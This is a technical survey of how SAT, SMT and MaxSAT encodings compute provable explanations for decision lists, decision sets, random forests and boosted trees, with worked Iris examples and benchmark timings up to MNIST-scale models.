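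The formula with 3.9 million clauses is weaker evidence of scalability than its size suggests. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva deliberately used the pairwise encoding, which takes many clauses to give each feature one value, to test the solver on larger formulas. With this encoding, a single feature with 2,800 distinct values produces about 3.9 million clauses, however short the decision list is. These clauses are easy for a solver because choosing one value immediately rules out the others.

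The experiments treated all data as categorical, so they do not cover lists with numeric thresholds such as "age above 40". Such lists also need clauses that link the thresholds, as in PyXAI's domain theory. The experiments also left out recent methods for learning sparse lists because the lists they produced had only a couple of rules. Explanations for lists that short should be easy to compute.

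No benchmark published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have timed explanations for longer decision lists. Yu and colleagues used the same learner on similar public data, so their lists are unlikely to be much longer. The 2026 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues cover boosted trees and neural networks, and their paper mentions decision lists only as a type of classifier. Hu and colleagues' rule ensembles add up weighted rules, which makes them closer to boosted trees than to decision lists. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) analyzes the theoretical complexity of explaining decision trees, sets and lists but doesn't time a solver.

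There is even less evidence for decision sets, whose rules have no order. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that removing the order does not make explanation easy. Without an order, rules for different classes can also conflict by matching the same input. Marques-Silva's survey outlines an encoding for sets without such conflicts but gives no timings. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) write in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that earlier work had not investigated formal explanations for decision sets.

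Their own experiments look for conflicts and redundant conditions and do not compute explanations. They trained 127 decision sets with Orange and gave a SAT-based program one hour for each. It ran out of time on 12. The others had 175 rules on average, and about half of all pairs of rules for different classes conflicted, meaning both could match the same input. If a set has no conflicts or redundant conditions, and every condition fixes a feature to one value, the features in the matching rule are already an abductive explanation. Because conflicts are so common, users of such sets can seldom rely on this shortcut.

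## Choosing an encoding for random forests and boosted trees

Unlike a decision list, which takes its prediction from a single rule, a tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, and how it combines them largely determines which encoding works. A single tree is easy to write as clauses, because each path from root to leaf is a rule and every input follows exactly one path, but the sum of the trees' outputs is hard to encode.

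Izza and colleagues cover three kinds of ensemble in one framework.

| Model | What each tree contributes | Encoding to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest with majority vote | One vote for one class | SAT |
| Random forest with weighted vote, as in scikit-learn | A probability for every class | MaxSAT |
| Boosted trees, as in XGBoost | A score for one class | MaxSAT |

Majority voting and probability averaging can give different predictions for the same forest, so a user should check which rule the deployed forest applies. Suppose two trees give class A a probability of 0.55 and class B 0.45, while a third tree gives B a probability of 1. A wins the majority vote two to one, but B wins the average by 0.63 to 0.37. An explanation computed under the wrong rule is not guaranteed to hold for the deployed forest.

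The MaxSAT encoding can handle all three models, since a majority vote is a weighted vote in which every leaf gives its class a weight of 1. Izza and colleagues also show how to turn a majority-vote forest into boosted trees, by copying each tree once per class and scoring each leaf 1 if it predicts that class and 0 otherwise. A forest with three trees and three classes becomes nine trees. SAT is still the natural choice for majority votes, because counts are easier to express in clauses than sums of scores.

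### Counting votes with SAT

The SAT encoding comes from Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*. A forest of three trees for the Iris data, which Izza and colleagues print in full, is enough to show how it works:

- Tree 1 looks at sepal length. If it is at most 5.55, the tree votes versicolor when sepal width is at most 2.75 and setosa otherwise. If it is above 5.55, the tree votes versicolor when petal width is at most 1.55 and virginica otherwise.
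- Tree 2 votes setosa if petal width is at most 0.75. Otherwise it votes versicolor when petal length is at most 4.75 and virginica when it is longer.
- Tree 3 looks only at petal width. It votes setosa up to 0.75, versicolor up to 1.65 and virginica above that.

A flower with sepal length 6.0, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2 gets two votes for setosa and one for versicolor.

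The encoding first replaces measurements with intervals. The trees compare petal width with 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65, which gives four intervals, and all petal widths in the same interval lead to the same votes. The encoding has a Boolean variable for each threshold, such as "petal width is at most 0.75", and one for each interval. Clauses keep these variables consistent, as PyXAI's domain theory does for its conditions. The solver fixes a feature by fixing the interval that contains its value.

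Each path then becomes one clause. The path in tree 2 that leads to versicolor reads

petal width ≤ 0.75, or petal length > 4.75, or tree 2 votes versicolor.

The three trees have ten paths and therefore ten such clauses. A few more clauses make each tree vote for exactly one class.

The last step compares vote counts. Let the forest have n trees and predict class c. A rival class k gets more votes than c exactly when

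(votes for k) + (trees that do not vote for c) ≥ n + 1.

This works because the number of trees that do not vote for c is n minus the votes for c. If k wins ties against c, a total of n is enough. A requirement that at least a given number of variables be true is called a cardinality constraint. Izza and Marques-Silva use a cardinality network to turn this constraint into clauses. The network sorts the true values to the front, so a single output shows whether the count reaches the bound.

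With two classes, the comparison simplifies to counting the rival's votes. In a forest of 100 trees, the rival needs 51 votes, or 50 if it wins ties. For the case where the rival wins ties, Izza and colleagues give the bound as half the number of trees, rounded down. That is correct for their forests of 100, but an odd number of trees requires rounding up, because rounding down in a forest of three would let the rival win with one vote against two.

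With more classes, a direct encoding would need a separate comparison for each rival to the predicted class. Izza and Marques-Silva reduce this to two comparisons, whatever the number of classes. Selector variables let the solver choose a rival and connect that rival's votes to a shared comparison. Two are needed because the bound depends on whether the rival comes before or after the predicted class in the tie-breaking order. A dummy class that always wins satisfies whichever comparison the solver is not using.

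For the flower above, petal width alone is an abductive explanation. Fixing petal width at 0.2 makes the path clauses force trees 2 and 3 to vote setosa, so no other class can get more than one vote. The solver reaches this contradiction by following forced consequences, without trying alternatives. In larger forests, fixing a few features leaves many trees' votes undetermined, so the solver has to search through combinations of them.

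### Adding scores with SMT

Encoding boosted trees requires sums of real numbers, which an SMT solver accepts directly. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) introduced the SMT encoding in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, using one real-valued variable for each tree's score and another for each class's total.

The six boosted trees from the earlier Iris example have 18 paths between them, and each path becomes an if-then statement. The first setosa tree contributes two:

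if petal length < 2.45, then r₁ = 0.42762;
if petal length ≥ 2.45, then r₁ = −0.21853.

After the paths come the class totals, with setosa as class 1, versicolor as class 2 and virginica as class 3:

v₁ = r₁ + r₄, v₂ = r₂ + r₅, v₃ = r₃ + r₆.

The final constraint, v₂ ≥ v₁ or v₃ ≥ v₁, requires another class to match or beat setosa's score. To test whether petal length alone explains the prediction for a flower with a petal length of 1.4, the solver adds "petal length < 2.45". The earlier hand calculation showed that neither of the other classes can then match setosa's score, so the constraints have no solution and petal length is sufficient.

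A forest with weighted votes works the same way, except that each leaf sets one number per class. Izza and Marques-Silva also wrote an SMT encoding for majority-vote forests. They report that it performed about as well as SMT did on boosted trees, but they give no times for it.

The 2019 experiments used the SMT solver Z3 on five datasets about income, loans, credit and reoffending, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. Checking whether an explanation from Anchor guaranteed the prediction took a single query, which ran for between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average. When the check failed, the program computed a correct explanation with the deletion algorithm, first trying to drop the features that Anchor had left out. These repairs added between 0.12 and 8.26 seconds to the average time per input. The German credit data, with 21 features, was the slowest to check and to repair.

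### Turning scores into weights with MaxSAT

*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) encodes the scores in the MaxSAT objective instead of writing their sums as constraints, so the solver adds the scores as it searches for the best total.

The hard clauses describe the thresholds and paths much as in the SAT encoding. Each path gets a Boolean variable that is true exactly when the input follows it, and the clauses allow one path per tree. Trees with a path in common share its variable, which happens often with XGBoost. The Iris ensemble, for example, needs only 11 path variables for its 18 leaves. Its two setosa trees make the same test, so they share one variable for a petal length below 2.45, with the combined score 0.42762 + 0.29522 = 0.72284.

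The weighted conditions express the lead of one rival class over the predicted class. A path that raises this lead by w becomes the condition "the input follows this path", with weight w. Weights must be positive, so a path that lowers the lead by w becomes the condition "the input does not follow this path", also with weight w. Each path converted this second way makes the total too high by w, so the program subtracts a constant at the end.

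The following table gives the query for versicolor against setosa, with only petal length fixed at 1.4.

| Weighted condition | Weight | Satisfied in the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| Not: petal length < 2.45 | 0.72284 | No |
| Petal length ≥ 2.45 | 0.41527 | No |
| Sepal width < 2.95 and petal width < 1.7 | 0.36131 | Yes |
| Not: sepal width < 2.95 and petal width ≥ 1.7 | 0.18947 | Yes |
| Sepal width < 2.95 and petal length < 4.85 | 0.27994 | Yes |
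| Not: sepal width < 2.95 and petal length ≥ 4.85 | 0.11330 | Yes |
| Not: sepal width ≥ 2.95 and petal length < 3 | 0.40355 | Yes |
| Not: sepal width ≥ 2.95 and petal length ≥ 3 | 0.06659 | Yes |

The weights of the satisfied conditions total 1.41416. The weights of the five conditions that begin with "not" total 1.49575, which is the constant to subtract. The result is −0.08159, the same lead as in the hand calculation, so versicolor cannot win. A second query, with its own weights, rules out virginica.

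### Making a long series of queries cheaper

An explanation for a model with 40 features and 11 classes can take up to 400 MaxSAT queries. Ignatiev and colleagues found in 2022 that restarting an ordinary MaxSAT solver for each query would repeat much of the work. They modified the RC2 solver, and most of their changes depend on its search method.

RC2 first tries to satisfy all the weighted conditions at once. If it can't, it finds a core, which is a set of conditions that cannot all hold given the hard clauses. It adds the smallest weight in the core to a running cost, relaxes the core so that one of its conditions may fail, and tries again. The first solution it finds has the lowest possible cost. In the versicolor query, the fixed petal length contradicts two conditions, so each is a core by itself. RC2 finds the one of weight 0.72284 first, then the one of weight 0.41527. The other six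 conditions can all hold together, so it finishes after two cores with a cost of 1.13811.

Early termination works because an explanation needs only the sign of the lead, not its exact size. If all eight conditions held, versicolor would lead by 1.05652, so it cannot win once the cost exceeds that figure, and the second core already raises the cost above it. The solver can also stop as soon as it finds an input on which the rival's lead is zero or more, even if a larger lead exists.

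Incremental solving keeps one solver per rival class for the whole explanation. The fixed features enter each query as assumptions, temporary conditions that the solver can drop afterwards without discarding its learned clauses. When a check succeeds, the solver can also report which assumptions its proof used, and the program can then free all the other features without testing them. On the sonar data, which has 60 features, an explanation took 33 checks on average, although some of the saving may come from features that no tree tests.

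A core from one query can also be reused in the next, saving one SAT call, if the assumptions behind it still hold. In the Iris example, the first two cores depend only on petal length, so they apply to every query in which petal length is fixed. A separate SAT solver records what each core depends on and uses unit propagation to identify which cores apply.

Unequal weights can also force the solver through a very long series of small steps. When a core contains conditions with different weights, the solver subtracts the smallest weight from each and has to deal with the remainders later. The usual remedy, called stratification, is to solve for the heaviest conditions first and then add lighter ones in groups. Existing rules for forming the groups failed on tree ensembles because almost every leaf has a unique score. Ignatiev and colleagues instead go through the weights from heaviest to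 lightest, adding each to the current group if it is closer to the group's mean than to the mean of all the lighter weights. In the virginica query, this puts 0.72452 with 0.72284 and 0.41645 with 0.41527, and leaves 0.16249 on its own.

In 2026, Izza and colleagues added a rule for the order in which to try rival classes. A check fails as soon as one rival can win, so trying the most likely winner first is faster. The program gives each class a score that rises when the class wins and decays over time. It also starts each search from the previous counterexample. Both ideas suit contrastive explanations, where successive counterexamples tend to be close together. They found that two or three classes accounted for most counterexamples, in long unbroken runs, and suggest that moving the latest winner to the front might work nearly as well.

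They measured two of these changes by switching them off. For abductive explanations of boosted trees, incremental solving was faster on 98.6% of inputs, with an average speedup of 2.6 times. Their more detailed breakdown cannot be right, because it puts the speedup above 3.5 times for 90% of inputs, which would make the average at least 3.1. The effect of the class-ordering method on contrastive explanations varied more between datasets.

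| Dataset | Classes | Average time without the method | Average time with it | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waveform-21 | 3 | 19.44 s | 2.59 s | 7.5 |
| waveform-40 | 3 | 24.36 s | 3.54 s | 6.9 |
| karhunen | 10 | 12.71 s | 4.40 s | 2.9 |

On simpler datasets, the speedup was often about twofold. Oddly, the largest gains come from data with three classes, where a better query order can save at most one of two queries. The saved queries may be the slow ones, which have to prove that a rival class cannot beat the predicted one. Much of the gain could also come from starting at the previous counterexample, since the experiment switched this off together with the ordering.

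### Majority-vote forests on 31 datasets

The benchmark of Izza and colleagues has 31 public tabular datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 11 classes. The majority-vote forests have 100 trees, with a maximum depth between 3 and 6 depending on the dataset.

Abductive explanations took at most 0.10 seconds on average on 17 of the datasets and less than 1 second on 29. The exceptions were karhunen, at 2.78 seconds, and vowel, at 1.15. Izza and colleagues mention three exceptions, apparently because they took the sentence from the 2021 paper, which included one more dataset. That dataset, letter, averaged 1.61 seconds. It has 26 classes, and its forest has 44,304 nodes and trees up to 8 levels deep.

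Where the 2021 paper gives the spread behind these averages, it shows no extreme cases. For karhunen, the slowest explanation took 14.64 seconds and the slowest single query took 1.41 seconds. For letter, the corresponding times were 6.91 and 3.31 seconds. Anchor was slower than the SAT method on 8,438 of 8,746 inputs, and its average time was 14 times as long.

Most of the slow forests have many classes, but explanation times also vary widely among two-class forests. The ionosphere and wpbc forests are similar in size, with 34 and 33 features, 2,096 and 2,432 nodes, and trees of depth 5, but an explanation took 0.03 seconds for ionosphere and 0.65 seconds for wpbc. The wpbc forest is also the least accurate in the benchmark, at 76%. Its votes may often be nearly even, which would leave the solver more combinations to rule out, but the published results do not include a test of this.

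Contrastive explanations averaged less than 1 second on every dataset. They took longer than abductive ones on 22 of the 31 datasets, although they are usually faster. The abductive times date from 2021 and the contrastive ones from 2026, so the difference may reflect what the programs measured. On the smallest forests, the contrastive times are about 0.05 seconds longer, which looks like a fixed overhead.

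### Boosted trees: MaxSAT against SMT

The main comparison between MaxSAT and SMT uses 21 datasets and comes from the 2022 paper, though Izza and colleagues reprint its results. Each model has 50 trees per class with a depth of 3 or 4, so an 11-class model has 550 trees. Over 3,665 inputs, MaxSAT took an average of 3.2 seconds and at most 42 seconds per abductive explanation. SMT took an average of 16.7 seconds and at most 1,482 seconds. The 2022 runs had no time limit, which is why SMT's maximum exceeds the 300-second limit that Izza and colleagues report for their own experiments.

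| Dataset | Features, classes | SMT: average (slowest) | MaxSAT: average (slowest) | Inputs on which SMT was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| texture | 40, 11 | 150.86 s (1,482 s) | 24.68 s (41 s) | 1% |
| vowel | 13, 11 | 60.50 s (464 s) | 11.94 s (18 s) | 2% |
| spambase | 57, 2 | 42.78 s (440 s) | 10.13 s (42 s) | 10% |
| pendigits | 16, 10 | 29.45 s (126 s) | 3.99 s (5.6 s) | 0% |
| biodegradation | 41, 2 | 14.70 s (234 s) | 2.31 s (5.3 s) | 31% |
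| glass2 | 9, 2 | 0.35 s (2.4 s) | 0.22 s (0.6 s) | 41% |
| ann-thyroid | 21, 3 | 0.13 s (2.8 s) | 0.11 s (0.5 s) | 80% |

The texture, vowel and spambase datasets account for about 80% of the total time under either method. Without them, the averages fall to about 0.8 seconds for MaxSAT and 3.4 seconds for SMT. These lower averages are a better guide for a model of ordinary size.

MaxSAT's running times are also more predictable. On the texture dataset, its slowest explanation took about 4 times as long as its fastest, compared with 116 times for SMT. This probably matters more than the average time to anyone who has to guarantee an explanation within a given time.

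The MaxSAT encoding outperforms the SMT encoding even though its formulas are larger. For the texture dataset, the SMT encoding has 2,073 variables and 4,576 constraints, and the MaxSAT encoding has 8,093 variables and 82,625 clauses. MaxSAT does better because its solver can learn more from a failed attempt. An SMT solver chooses truth values for the thresholds and passes the resulting sums to a separate arithmetic procedure. A contradiction between sums of 50 scores can involve many leaves, and a clause containing that many leaves rules out few other assignments. The MaxSAT solver, RC2, adds a new Boolean variable for each core it relaxes, and these variables record how many of the core's conditions fail. Ignatiev and colleagues credit them with letting the solver learn about the long sums. The solver can then reuse a fact about part of a sum in later steps and queries.

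Incremental solving probably explains only part of MaxSAT's speed advantage over SMT. If turning it off made MaxSAT 2.6 times slower throughout, MaxSAT's average time would be about 8 seconds, still half that of SMT.

SMT remains a reasonable choice for small models. It was faster than both MaxSAT and Anchor on about 19% of all inputs and on 80% of those from ann-thyroid. Its average time on that dataset was still slightly higher than MaxSAT's because a few inputs were slow. The SMT encoding is also shorter and easier to write, which makes it a good independent check on explanations from the MaxSAT program.

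SMT does relatively better on contrastive explanations. Izza and colleagues found it competitive with MaxSAT or faster on small two-class models, where the explanation often has a single feature. They suggest that the solver can reuse counterexamples it has already found, whereas the proofs that dominate the computation of an abductive explanation force it to start over. On larger models with many classes, SMT reached the time limit and MaxSAT did not.

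Anchor's speed is more competitive on the hardest models. It averaged 6.74 seconds on spambase, less than MaxSAT's average, and was the fastest method on 48% of the texture inputs and 56% of the vowel inputs. Its running time depends on how many samples it draws, not on how hard a proof is.

### Forests with weighted votes

No Boolean encoding existed for forests with weighted votes until the recent work of Izza and colleagues. Their MaxSAT encoding replaces each tree with one copy per class and uses that class's probabilities as the copy's leaf scores. The copies have identical paths, so they can share path variables.

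The results resemble those for boosted trees. MaxSAT found every abductive explanation within a minute, and within 30 seconds on karhunen, pendigits and texture. SMT was competitive on easy models but timed out on several harder ones.

As a rough comparison, contrastive explanations took an average of 0.31 seconds for majority-vote forests, 1.30 seconds for boosted trees (median 0.40) and 3.51 seconds for weighted-vote forests (median 1.0). The factor of 11 between the two kinds of forest partly reflects their size, since the majority-vote forests always have 100 trees, while the weighted-vote forests have 50 per class and therefore up to 550. A fair test would explain the same trained forest under both voting rules, but none of these papers includes one.

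A majority-vote forest is the safest choice for someone who has not yet trained the model and needs fast explanations. Hu and colleagues' SAT encoding of the rounded model is one alternative to MaxSAT for an existing model with weighted votes or scores.

### Cheaper approximations and regression trees

Audemard and colleagues, the developers of PyXAI, have worked on methods that avoid some or all of the solver queries. Izza and colleagues review these methods in some detail, but they are competitors of Audemard's group.

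For boosted trees, Audemard and colleagues replace the solver with a polynomial-time bound. After freeing a feature, they find the worst score each tree could still give, add these scores, and check whether the prediction still holds. If it does, the feature can safely stay free. The bound is sometimes too pessimistic because the worst cases of different trees may need contradictory inputs. Suppose one tree gives a rival class 1 point if x < 5 and −1 otherwise, and another gives it 1 point if x ≥ 5 and −1 otherwise. The rival's total is always 0, but the bound is 2.

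The result therefore guarantees the prediction but may contain unnecessary features, and in the worst case it contains every feature. On the Iris flower, the bound gives the same answer as the solver at every step, since the best leaves for versicolor are compatible. Izza and colleagues regard the method as a useful first pass that quickly removes some features before an exact solver processes the rest. When Audemard and colleagues combined it with the 2022 MaxSAT program, it typically saved a few seconds, and more on two-class datasets with thousands of binary features.

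Majority reasons apply a similar idea to two-class forests with majority votes. A majority reason fixes enough features to guarantee that more than half of the trees vote for the predicted class. Checking a single tree takes polynomial time, so checking a majority reason is much easier than reasoning about the whole forest. But a majority reason can include features that an abductive explanation would leave out. Suppose three trees vote yes if x₁ = 1, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, respectively. For the input (1, 1), fixing x₂ is enough for an abductive explanation, because one of the first two trees always votes yes. But fixing x₂ guarantees only the third tree's vote, so the majority reason has to fix x₁ as well. Audemard and colleagues use MaxSAT to find the smallest majority reason, which still need not be an abductive explanation. They have also added constraints that let users specify which features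 they prefer.

A boosted regression model predicts a number rather than a class, so Audemard and colleagues ask which features keep the output within a chosen interval. They first apply the polynomial bound, then use a MILP solver to reduce the remaining features, testing them in batches. For contrastive explanations, a single MILP query finds the smallest set of changes that moves the output to where the user wants it. Izza and colleagues object that nobody has compared this MILP encoding with SMT or MaxSAT. They expect it to be slower, because tree ensembles produce many Boolean variables and MILP solvers do better on models with more arithmetic, such as neural networks.

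No independent group appears to have timed the PyXAI methods against the SAT and MaxSAT programs on the same models. The closest outside work is *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024), which uses a logic solver to select a few rules from an ensemble to imitate its behaviour. Takemura and Inoue describe their approach as heuristic, and the selected rules do not guarantee any prediction, so the running times do not show how long a proof takes.

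## Where tree ensembles become too large to explain

Izza and colleagues recommend their SAT and MaxSAT methods for ensembles with up to 100 trees per class and a depth of at most 6. They consider depths of 8 to 10 and above intractable for any solver. Their recommendation goes beyond their benchmarks, which used boosted ensembles with 50 trees per class and a depth of at most 4, on data with at most 64 features.

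Hu and colleagues applied the same MaxSAT method to seven larger boosted-tree models, trained on MNIST images with 784 pixels and ten classes. All seven are within the recommended range, yet an explanation took at least 48 minutes on average. For the model with 30 trees per class and depth 6, only 87 of 100 runs finished within two hours. The recommended range is therefore unreliable outside tabular data with a few dozen features.

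### Depth

Izza and colleagues argue that depth is limited because the number of clauses grows in proportion to the size of the trees, while the number of literals (Boolean variables or their negations) grows exponentially.

A simple count does not support this argument. A binary tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, and the path to each leaf has at most d conditions. Each path has one clause, which contains its conditions and the result at the leaf, so a tree adds at most 2ᵈ path clauses and at most 2ᵈ × (d + 1) literals in total.

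| Depth | Most leaves per tree | Most literals in its path clauses | The same for 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 64 | 448 | 44,800 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,304 | 230,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11,264 | 1,126,400 |

The numbers of clauses and literals grow exponentially with depth because the tree does. A tree of depth d produces at most d + 1 times as many literals as clauses, or 11 times as many at depth 10. The MaxSAT encoding also needs clauses from each leaf back to its conditions, which roughly triple the number of literals. Even so, 100 full trees of depth 10 produce only about 3 million literals, which is not a large formula for a modern SAT solver.

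The size of the MNIST formulas is also roughly proportional to the number of distinct paths. The MaxSAT encoding has about 35 clauses per distinct path for the model with 70 trees per class and depth 4, and about 39 for the model with 20 trees per class and depth 6.

Izza and colleagues are also inconsistent about where the limit lies, since another passage in their paper treats depths of up to 8 as tractable. They ran no model deeper than 6. The letter forest in the 2021 benchmark of Izza and Marques-Silva does reach depth 8, and it has about 22,200 leaves, more than the number of distinct paths in any of the MNIST tree models. An explanation took less than 2 seconds on average, so depth 8 does not by itself make an ensemble intractable. Boosted trees of the same depth could still be too slow, because the forest uses majority voting, which is easier to encode.

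Deep trees are a problem mainly because they can have so many leaves. A full tree of depth 10 has 16 times as many as one of depth 6, and solving time can grow faster than the number of leaves. With 30 trees, *PINE* (2026), a method for pruning boosted trees while preserving their predictions, took an average of 3.82 seconds at depth 2 and 932.75 seconds at depth 5. Its runtime rose by a factor of 244, while the maximum number of leaves rose only eightfold. Part of the increase came from extra iterations, but the time per iteration rose about fortyfold. Pruning is a different task from explanation, so these figures do not apply directly to explanation.

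### Number of trees

Complexity results suggest that the number of trees is the main difficulty. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) analyzes algorithms whose running time is on the order of mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each, which is the number of ways to choose one leaf from every tree. The six Iris trees have 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 576 such combinations, although many contain contradictory conditions. If the number of trees is constant, mᵏ is a polynomial in m, so most kinds of explanation can be computed in polynomial time, the exception being the smallest abductive explanation.

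For ensembles of ordinary size, this bound is extremely large and does not predict solver times. It is about 10⁸⁴³ for 700 trees with 16 leaves each and about 10³⁶¹ for 200 trees with 64 leaves each, yet the two MNIST models with these dimensions take about equally long to explain. The number of distinct paths, which is nearly equal in the two models, is a much better guide to solver time.

The table gives Hu and colleagues' results for all seven models. Each time is an average over the runs that finished within two hours, and the number in brackets is how many of the 100 runs did so.

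| Trees per class, depth | Distinct paths | Test accuracy | MaxSAT, exact scores | SAT, two decimals | SAT, one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, depth 4 | 10,145 | 96.6% | 2,853 s (100) | 3,713 s (21) | 70 s (100) |
| 80, depth 4 | 11,501 | 96.8% | 3,647 s (100) | 3,092 s (3) | 111 s (100) |
| 90, depth 4 | 12,852 | 96.9% | 4,448 s (100) | 2,441 s (2) | 140 s (99) |
| 100, depth 4 | 14,199 | 97.0% | 4,940 s (92) | 4,593 s (2) | 354 s (100) |
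| 40, depth 5 | 10,984 | 96.5% | 3,431 s (100) | 4,020 s (16) | 62 s (100) |
| 20, depth 6 | 10,444 | 95.7% | 3,025 s (100) | 2,278 s (68) | 39 s (100) |
| 30, depth 6 | 14,587 | 96.5% | 5,183 s (87) | 4,012 s (19) | 234 s (100) |

At depth 4, going from 70 to 80 trees per class added about 800 seconds to the average MaxSAT time, and going from 80 to 90 added about the same. At 100 trees per class, the average is at least 5,121 seconds if each unfinished run counts as two hours. The time rose steadily over this range, with no sign of an exponential jump, but it grew faster than the model. Going from 70 to 100 trees per class, a 43% increase, took at least 79% more time. The extra trees raised test accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so a user who needs explanations has good reason to choose the smallest model that is accurate enough.

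Models at the upper end of the recommended range are much larger than any of these. The model with 30 trees per class and depth 6 has about 490 distinct paths for every tree per class. At that rate, a model with 100 trees per class would have nearly 49,000 paths, more than three times as many as the largest tree model tested.

### What 784 pixels and ten classes change

Hu and colleagues' tabular model for the vowel data has almost the same dimensions as an MNIST model. Both have 70 trees per class and depth 4, but the vowel model has 11 classes instead of ten. No explanation for their tabular models took longer than 13.58 seconds on the same laptop. The average explanation for the MNIST model took at least 210 times as long as any explanation for the vowel model.

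Most of this difference can come from the number of queries. The vowel data has 13 features and 10 rival classes, so an explanation needs at most 13 × 10 = 130 MaxSAT queries. An MNIST explanation can need up to 784 × 9 = 7,056, or 54 times as many. If both needed the maximum, each MNIST query would take at least four times as long as a vowel query. The actual counts are lower, so this breakdown is rough.

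Having ten classes multiplies the maximum number of queries by nine, because each check compares the predicted class with nine rivals. With only two digits to tell apart, each check would have one rival and an explanation would need at most 784 queries. Adding a class to a boosted-tree model also adds a set of trees, but each comparison still involves the scores of only two classes.

Queries on the MNIST model are probably slower for at least two reasons. The model has 2.7 times as many distinct paths as the vowel model. Its tests are also spread over hundreds of pixels, so fixing one pixel settles fewer of them. Late in the deletion algorithm, when many pixels are free, most trees can still reach many different leaves, and the solver has to rule out combinations of them.

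This difference is larger than one would expect from formula size alone. In Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 experiments on tabular data, the largest boosted-tree formula had 102,611 clauses, and every run finished within five minutes. The smallest MNIST formula has 358,587 clauses, only 3.5 times as many.

On the MNIST model with 70 trees per class, MaxSAT took between 2,017 and 3,721 seconds per image. This narrow range suggests that the time goes into thousands of moderately slow queries rather than a few extremely hard ones, so testing pixels in groups might help. Izza and colleagues tried QuickXplain, which tests features in groups, and found no benefit in their initial tests, but those used at most 64 features. Group testing works best when most features turn out to be unnecessary, but Hu and colleagues, who tested pixels one at a time, do not report how many pixels their explanations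 contain.

### Rounding the scores

The precision of the leaf scores hardly affects the size of the MaxSAT encoding, because each score is a weight in the objective. But even with early termination, MaxSAT does more work than an explanation requires, because it searches for the rival's largest lead when only the sign of that lead is needed.

Hu and colleagues instead use a SAT solver to decide directly whether a rival can match or beat the predicted class. This requires a pseudo-Boolean constraint, which sets a minimum for a weighted sum of true-or-false variables. The weights must be whole numbers, and large weights produce large formulas, so they round the scores to one or two decimals before scaling them up, then divide the weights by any common factor. The maximum number of queries stays the same.

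With one decimal place, the average time for the model with 70 trees per class fell from 2,853 seconds to 70 seconds. With two decimal places, only 21 of the 100 runs finished. The second decimal place increases the number of variables in the formula about sevenfold.

The guarantee then covers only the rounded model. Rounding the model to one decimal place gives a test accuracy of 96.7%, and rounding to two gives 96.6%, compared with 96.6% for the original. Hu and colleagues do not report how many individual predictions change.

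Rounding the leaf scores can change an explanation, as it does for the six-tree Iris ensemble. With exact scores, petal length alone guarantees setosa. With scores rounded to one decimal, setosa's leaf scores become 0.4 and 0.3, as do versicolor's two best scores, so both classes can reach 0.7. Hu and colleagues' method treats a tie as a counterexample, so petal length is no longer enough. With the features in the same order as before, the deletion algorithm returns sepal width and petal length. These two features still guarantee the prediction in the original model, but sepal width is redundant there. With two decimals, setosa leads by 0.73 to 0.64, and petal length is again enough.

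Rounding can also hide a counterexample, which is a more serious error. Suppose that on some input the predicted class has two leaf scores of 0.36 and a rival class has scores of 0.44 and 0.34. The rival wins by 0.78 to 0.72, but after rounding to one decimal place it loses by 0.7 to 0.8. An explanation based on the rounded scores could then be false for the original model.

Rounding to one decimal changes each score by at most 0.05. A comparison between two classes with 70 trees each adds up 140 scores, so the lead could change by as much as 7, although many of the errors would normally cancel. With two decimals, the maximum is 0.7. Rounding the predicted class's scores down and the rival's scores up would preserve the guarantee, because any proof would then also hold for the original model, but the explanations might contain unnecessary features. Hu and colleagues do not test this variant.

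Rounding to one decimal also becomes less effective as the ensemble grows. At depth 4, increasing the trees per class from 70 to 100 raised the average SAT time fivefold, from 70 to 354 seconds, and the slowest run from 992 to 4,768 seconds. SAT's speedup over MaxSAT fell from about 41 times to about 14 times.

Among models with similar numbers of paths, the deeper ones were easier for the SAT method, so a limit based on depth alone would wrongly favour the shallower ones. With one decimal, the method averaged 39 seconds on the model with 20 trees per class and depth 6, and 70 seconds on the one with 70 trees per class and depth 4. With two decimals, 68 runs finished for the deeper model and 21 for the shallower one. A possible reason is that comparing two classes means adding 40 scores in the deeper model and 140 in the shallower one.

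Constraint programming might avoid some of this overhead. It uses variables with several possible values, so one variable can represent all the intervals of a feature. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint programming to find the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen class. Across ten datasets, this method performed better overall than MaxSAT and MILP. MaxSAT did particularly well on majority-vote forests of moderate size, and MILP was competitive on weighted-vote models with a moderate number of thresholds per feature.

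These results are only indirect evidence for abductive explanations, which require a long series of proofs rather than finding one optimal solution. The datasets had at most 59 features after conversion to numbers and at most three classes, so they do not test the combination of many features and many classes that makes MNIST slow.

### Rule ensembles as a substitute

Hu and colleagues also propose replacing the tree ensemble with a rule ensemble. Each rule has a list of conditions and a score for one class. If an input meets all the conditions, the rule adds its score to that class. A default rule gives every class a starting score, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Unlike in a decision list, several rules can apply at once, and their order does not matter.

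Any tree ensemble can be rewritten as rules, one per path, but this does not make it smaller. Hu and colleagues instead train new models with Boomer, a boosting program that learns rules directly. The user sets the number of rules in advance. Adding a condition to a rule does not change that number, whereas adding a level to a tree can double its number of paths.

On 21 tabular datasets, the rule ensembles were usually smaller than the boosted trees and almost as accurate.

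| Model and method | Average size | Average test accuracy | Average time | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, MaxSAT | 400.9 paths | 93.3% | 0.72 s | 13.58 s |
| Rules, MaxSAT | 129.7 rules | 93.1% | 0.09 s | 1.18 s |
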